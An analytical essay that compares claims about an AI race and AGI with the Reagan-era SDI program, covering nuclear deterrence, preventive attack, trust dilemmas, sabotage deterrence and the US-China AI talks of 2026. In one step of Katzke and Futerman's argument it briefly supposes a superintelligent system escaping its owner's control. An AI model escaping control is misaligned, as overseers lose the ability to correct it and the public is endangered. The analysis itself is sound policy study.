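They should not assume that every surprise will be a delay either. AI has recently improved at hacking faster than expected. AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell by almost half in three months, and its staff expected one test to last, but the first models strong enough to challenge it passed. SDI's managers were hardly ever surprised by fast progress. Lindsay's near-zero chance for 2041 is as overconfident as a promise of AGI by 2027, since people whose best guess is the late 2040s would normally allow a fair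 chance that it comes several years earlier.

A technology's effects can also come long after the technology itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organizations will change more slowly and so limit how quickly AI has effects. Horowitz and Kahn's examples of electricity and cars support this. An official could accept an early date for AGI and still expect hospitals, armies and factories to take many more years to reorganize around it.

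### Would it be decisive in war?

Claims that AGI would give one country a decisive military advantage resemble SDI's promises most closely, because they are about defeating an opponent who can respond. Fearon makes the best case against them, and he deliberately covers everything from current AI to superintelligence. His argument has four steps:

1. A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army.
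2. To take that power away, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all the weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them.
3. Either would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right the first time, with no realistic test beforehand and an opponent working to prevent it.
4. A country with AGI therefore still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one, or force it to give up anything truly vital.

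Fearon's example is North Korea. It has about 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. AGI could make the American economy many times larger without changing that.

An attacker launching a first strike has to find every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden bomb at about the same time. With an independent 95 percent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, it would have only about a 60 percent chance of destroying all ten. One breakthrough that exposed every submarine at once would greatly improve the odds, but the attacker would have to risk its own cities on a method it had never used in war. Parnas made the same objection to SDI's software, and a more intelligent computer does not remove that objection.

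The opponent also has many ways to respond. It can add decoys, or choose its attack routes by tossing a coin in private, which no intelligence could predict without seeing the result. It can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and use printed codes. It can move its submarines into a large lake, beyond the reach of enemy ships. If missiles no longer get through, it can send nuclear torpedoes or smuggle bombs into the enemy's cities in advance. Fearon seems to doubt that AGI would catch every smuggler, writing that this "would really be something."

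Some authors think this underestimates AGI. Zweibelson calls it the ultimate asymmetric weapon, which exceeds even nuclear precedents and cannot be contained by ordinary military frameworks. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* suggests that superintelligence might disable China's nuclear forces by methods nobody can yet imagine. Nobody could refute that. Fearon answers that if people may credit AGI with any power that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all work on it everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, since nobody could trust even their own government with it.

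Fearon's weakest assumption is that the defender will have enough time. Air-gapping a command system or building new submarines takes years, and AI's hacking ability changed enormously between April and November 2026. Fearon wrote in 2025 that he would be surprised if engineers could not find clever ways to protect military communications. That was a reasonable guess, but the Zero Energy result casts some doubt on it. The result does not show that he was wrong, because Zero Energy was a company network rather than an isolated nuclear command system.

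The argument also applies only to countries with nuclear weapons, and only to their most important interests. Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country win a conventional war or seize territory that its opponent would not risk a nuclear war to keep. He thinks one side's conventional forces could gain a great deal, at least for a while, if only that side could find all the flaws in its own systems while disabling the other's. His example is China disabling American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But better targeting might favor the defender, since an attacking army has to cross open ground.

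How much a country could gain depends partly on how long its lead lasts. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months. In hacking, AISI found that the best open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that open models might take longer to match the more recent jumps.

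A lead of a few months is worth more when progress is fast. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lead of four to seven months lets the leader's models complete tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the follower's. That could matter a lot in espionage or in the first days of a conventional war, but it would not let the leader find every one of the follower's submarines.

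## 2025 to 2026: can belief in AGI move states before the technology exists?

Governments act on what they expect a rival's technology to do, even when those expectations are wrong. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that the risk of war depends less on AGI's real pace and effects than on what leaders believe about them. The collection's editors call this the difference between strategic reality and strategic perception. Fearon's argument that AGI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power is about strategic reality, so even if it is correct, it would not prevent war if Chinese leaders believed the Americans who say AGI could.

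Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thinks countries would then need more than a few years to build it into their economies and armed forces. He worries about what happens in the meantime. For AI to cause a war, it has to give leaders a motive to attack, and deterrence has to fail. SDI met only the first condition. Some Soviet officials feared a first strike from space in 1985 and 1986, but the Soviet Union did not attack over it.

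### When an attack would look worthwhile

The danger Mueller links most closely to AGI is preventive attack, a country's attempt to stop or slow a rival's progress before it is too late. The targets could be laboratories, chip factories, data centers, power lines, the models themselves or the people who build them. The methods range from missiles and assassination to cyberattacks that the victim might mistake for accidents.

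A calculation with invented numbers shows why leaders' beliefs matter. Suppose leaders count a rival's decisive advantage as a loss of 100 and a major war as a loss of 200. Bombing the rival's data centers has a 50 percent chance of preventing the advantage and a 10 percent chance of starting a war. If *p* is the chance that the advantage is coming, the attack prevents an expected loss of 50 × *p* and adds an expected loss of 20. Leaders who believe *p* is above 40 percent would think the attack worthwhile, even if the true figure is 1 percent.

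Suppose a covert cyberattack has only a 10 percent chance of preventing the advantage, but only a 1 percent chance of starting a war. It prevents an expected loss of 10 × *p* and adds an expected loss of 2, so leaders need only think *p* is above 20 percent for the attack to seem worthwhile. Mueller also argues that a great-power war is the easiest kind to deter because its costs are so obvious, while a small attack that nobody can trace is much harder to deter, though it usually achieves less.

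Fearon also thinks a leader is unlikely to launch a nuclear first strike just because AI seems to have improved the odds of success. He is more concerned about a crisis in which each side fears the other is about to strike. In such a crisis, an exaggerated belief about AGI could matter even if it had caused no trouble for years.

### The uncertain years before AGI

Sarah Kreps, another political scientist in the RAND collection, argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI arrives, which she calls the "pre-AGI zone". Her argument builds on the security dilemma, in which steps one country takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The second country cannot tell whether the first is preparing to defend or to attack, so it assumes the worst and arms itself, which alarms the first. Kreps points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each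 other's forces and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

AI could make this worse because much of its progress is in code and data that companies keep private, whereas satellites can count missile silos. Kreps therefore wants AGI to come quickly and fairly openly. Other governments would be able to see test results and how much computing power each project used, though companies would not have to publish their models. She also hopes that AGI could simulate crises, so that rivals could see how the other side might interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

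SDI gives some support to her diagnosis. Soviet fear was strongest when nobody could say what the program would produce. That fear had faded by 1987, when Soviet leaders had plans for countermeasures, though the United States had finished nothing. This is evidence for the value of clarity, but it adds little to the case for speed.

Openness can also cause alarm if the published claims are too optimistic. Gorbachev's advisers had passed him the most hopeful American estimates, and accurate test results would have reassured him more. The same distinction applies to AI companies, which publish both forecasts of AGI and measured scores.

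Moving faster might not shorten the uncertain period much, either. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so doubling the pace would still leave 7 to 15 years of doubt. And since people disagree about what counts as AGI, its arrival might not end the doubt. Kreps also acknowledges that a country that reveals its progress could lose ground to one that keeps its own secret. Brundage, writing in the same collection, thinks speed is itself a danger because companies in a hurry neglect safety and security.

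### Does racing defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should conclude that a race is too dangerous. They write about superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, because the case for a decisive military advantage is clearest there. Their argument runs as follows:

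1. The case for racing assumes that the first country to build superintelligence could defeat any other, including one with nuclear weapons.
2. It also assumes that governments understand this and put their own survival first.
3. A rival government would then see an American project as a threat to its existence, and might attack before the project was complete.
4. If the project succeeded, a system able to defeat a superpower would be just as dangerous to its owner if it escaped control.
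5. Even under control, it would give the people who directed it enough power to overwhelm democratic checks at home.
6. A race therefore threatens the security and freedom that it is supposed to protect.

Katzke and Futerman allow three exceptions to the third step. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but that would contradict the case for racing. It might not know about the project, but that is unlikely if the project needs enormous data centers. Or it might expect to win, but that requires a close race, which the United States could lose.

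Katzke and Futerman do not claim that superintelligence would really bring a decisive advantage. An official who doubts that it would can reject their conclusion, but then loses the main reason to race for superintelligence. That official could still want a general lead in AI for economic or military reasons, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a separate policy.

They call the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, both countries prefer mutual restraint, but each would rather race than hold back alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a country scores 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other races. If *q* is the chance that the other country holds back, holding back scores 4*q* on average and racing scores 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), or *q* + 2. Holding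 back is better only if *q* is more than two-thirds.

Overselling AGI could do harm even if the technology doesn't exist. Each announcement that an American company is close to AGI, or that the United States must win the race, gives Beijing a reason to lower its estimate of *q*.

The argument is weakest in its ranking of the outcomes. Leaders who were confident they could control superintelligence and did not mind concentrating power might prefer winning to mutual restraint, which would put them back in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection would not help much, because such leaders would want to cheat.

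Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. In the RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more pessimistic about verifying agreements on AI in general. They say AI's military and civilian uses overlap so much that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. Their view fits current AI better, since the laboratories that say they are working toward AGI also sell AI models to the public.

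### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of preventive attack could create stability, because states could deter one another from bidding for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any attempt.

The proposal borrows from nuclear deterrence, in which a country retaliates after an attack that is hard to miss. Sabotage of an AI project would have to come before the project succeeded, so a rival country would have to judge from outside how close the project was. A company that exaggerated its progress to attract investors could provoke an attack meant for a system that did not exist, while a government that was close to success would have good reason to hide it.

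Mueller mentions their idea when discussing whether the United States might reassure rivals by leaving its AI infrastructure open to attack. He sees physical and political obstacles. The American AI industry would be hard to keep vulnerable on purpose because it is very large, has many spare parts and belongs mostly to private companies. Every measure that protects it from thieves and terrorists would also weaken the reassurance.

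Retaliation in kind may not deter a country that is losing. Mueller compares this to chess, where a player might give up a rook to take a queen. If China were well behind, it could improve its position by destroying American data centers, even if it lost some of its own in return. Washington would have to threaten something worse, and China might not believe that Washington would follow through over a cyberattack.

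Sabotage also works best when nobody can trace it, but a deterrent threat works only if the other side knows who is making it. A government that secretly damaged a rival's training run might delay the project without deterring the rival.

### How talk of a race can start one

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that American officials may be creating the competition they describe. One country speeds up its investment because it thinks the other is racing. The other sees this as a sign of hostility and speeds up its own investment, so both then have better evidence of a race than they had at the start.

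Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, found something like this in reactions to R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained it on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. A congressional committee concluded that the rules had gaps and needed tightening, while the Chinese state news agency Xinhua concluded that they had failed and that sanctions only pushed Chinese companies to innovate. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told colleagues that people were calling R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite of 1957.

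American officials responded to R1 by calling for more energy and faster construction, even though the model seemed to need far less computing power than its American rivals, which could have been a reason to build fewer data centers. They used the news to argue for what they already wanted, as Soviet ministries had used SDI to get money for their own weapons.

But R1 was a working model that anyone could try, while Reagan's shield was only a plan. The reaction to R1 is good evidence that governments see real products as part of a race. It is much weaker evidence about whether a promise of AGI alone could influence them.

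### How China's responses compare with Moscow's

Moscow's responses to SDI included inaction, imitation, bargaining and cheaper countermeasures, and China's behavior in 2025 and 2026 partly resembles each of them.

China has imitated American AI much more successfully than Moscow imitated SDI. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Arbel and Tokson also cite Anthropic's report that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their models on Claude's answers. This is copying rather than sabotage, and it requires a successful American model.

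Because copying is so quick, China may be able to wait. Mueller suggests that Beijing could act as a "fast follower", letting American companies find out what works and then using it more effectively. Its leaders may also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. A follower could even benefit from an oversold American project. If the project fails, the Americans bear the cost, and if it succeeds, espionage and copying may close much of the gap.

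From outside, a state waiting to copy another's AGI would look a lot like an indifferent one, but it might take AGI very seriously and still see no need to get there first. Moscow's early inaction was different, because SDI had produced nothing to copy.

China also has ways to reduce the value of an American lead. In commercial AI, R1's efficiency let China stay competitive with fewer advanced chips. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems are not on networks, so hackers cannot easily disrupt them. Katzke and Futerman cite China's recent nuclear buildup as a reason to doubt its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, not as a response to AI. None of this shows Beijing preparing specifically for AGI, as the Soviet Union prepared to get past an American missile defense.

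The clearest evidence about Chinese spending is Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement in November 2026 that there had been few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China could buy under license. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his explanation that China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind.

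A government that expected to lose a race to AGI within two years would presumably buy every good chip it could while it developed its own. The small number of orders suggests that Beijing cares more about long-term independence. But Bessent was defending American chip policy, and China might have avoided the H200 because Washington could cut off the supply at any time.

### The talks of autumn 2026

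On September 20, 2026, Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the negotiators did not discuss chip export controls. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations, which also covered tariffs.

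During Xi Jinping's state visit later that week, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in the autumn and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they did not make clear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. But Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it only AI. The American name makes a channel for ordinary AI accidents sound like an agreement about machines that surpass people, so anyone who counted official mentions of superintelligence would greatly overestimate how much the two governments were discussing AGI.

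Each government also had reservations. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's foreign ministry welcomed further talks with Washington but wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

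On November 16 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers that Chinese companies rent. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Ng (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that large disputes over chips and export controls remained.

Bessent said afterward that the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for cooperation on AI's security risks and said that AI should always remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. The two accounts are compatible, but the commitment is weak because only one side has described it in detail.

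The bargain in these talks was much smaller than the one Gorbachev offered at Reykjavik. None of the terms announced in 2026 required either country to give up a weapon, a chip or a model. Another difference is that Washington proposed the incident alerts, whereas Moscow had pressed for limits on SDI.

The talks do not show that American claims about AGI frightened Beijing into negotiating, because existing AI gave both governments enough reason to talk. Bessent, for example, complained of "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using in cyberattacks.

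### Why the effect of AGI claims is hard to isolate

The missile defense proposed under SDI had no use until it was built, so a Soviet program to defeat it was at least a possible sign that Moscow took the proposal seriously. But companies and armies can already use AI, so a Chinese leader who was certain that AGI would never arrive would still want data centers, good models and a domestic chip industry.

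The export controls also make it harder to tell whether belief in AGI is moving states. A country that cannot buy the best chips has a reason to make its own, whatever it thinks of Altman's forecasts. If China invests more in chips after an American official talks about dominance, the cause could be the speech, the latest restriction or the money AI companies are earning.

Historians had a milder version of this problem with the Soviet package of July 1985, but Kataev's papers let them identify the projects that predated SDI. China's internal records on AI are secret.

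Some decisions would still suggest that Beijing believes AGI is coming. It might pay for a huge training project with no likely customers, redesign its nuclear command system specifically to withstand a superintelligent attacker, or give up something valuable in return for limits on American research. These steps would make little sense for a government that expected only better versions of today's AI. A change in Chinese policy could also be evidence if it followed a prominent forecast rather than a new model or a new export rule.

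### When an oversold effort would move a rival

Exaggerated claims about AGI could push a rival toward concessions if its leaders thought the effort to build AGI might succeed and saw no cheap way to copy it or protect themselves. They would also need to be offered a deal. Reagan would not trade SDI away, and in September 2026 the American negotiators kept chip controls, the restrictions China would most like lifted, out of the AI talks.

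Without an acceptable deal, the same fear could provoke a crash program or an attack. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, whose leaders started a disastrous war because they thought their position would only get worse. The danger would be greater if a government believed it had little time and could hide its role. Officials who wanted money for their own AI projects would have a reason to encourage the fear.

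The claims would probably have little effect on leaders who did not believe them, trusted their nuclear forces to survive, or expected to catch up within months. China is closest to this position in 2026 because its nuclear weapons would be very hard to eliminate and its best models are not far behind the American ones.

American export controls on chips could give China's leaders much more reason to worry about American promises of dominance, even if AGI were no closer. Arbel and Tokson point out that knowledge about AI spreads quickly, while the lead in the machines that make the most advanced chips has lasted for decades. If the controls increased China's lag in AI from months to years, China could no longer count on following closely behind the United States.
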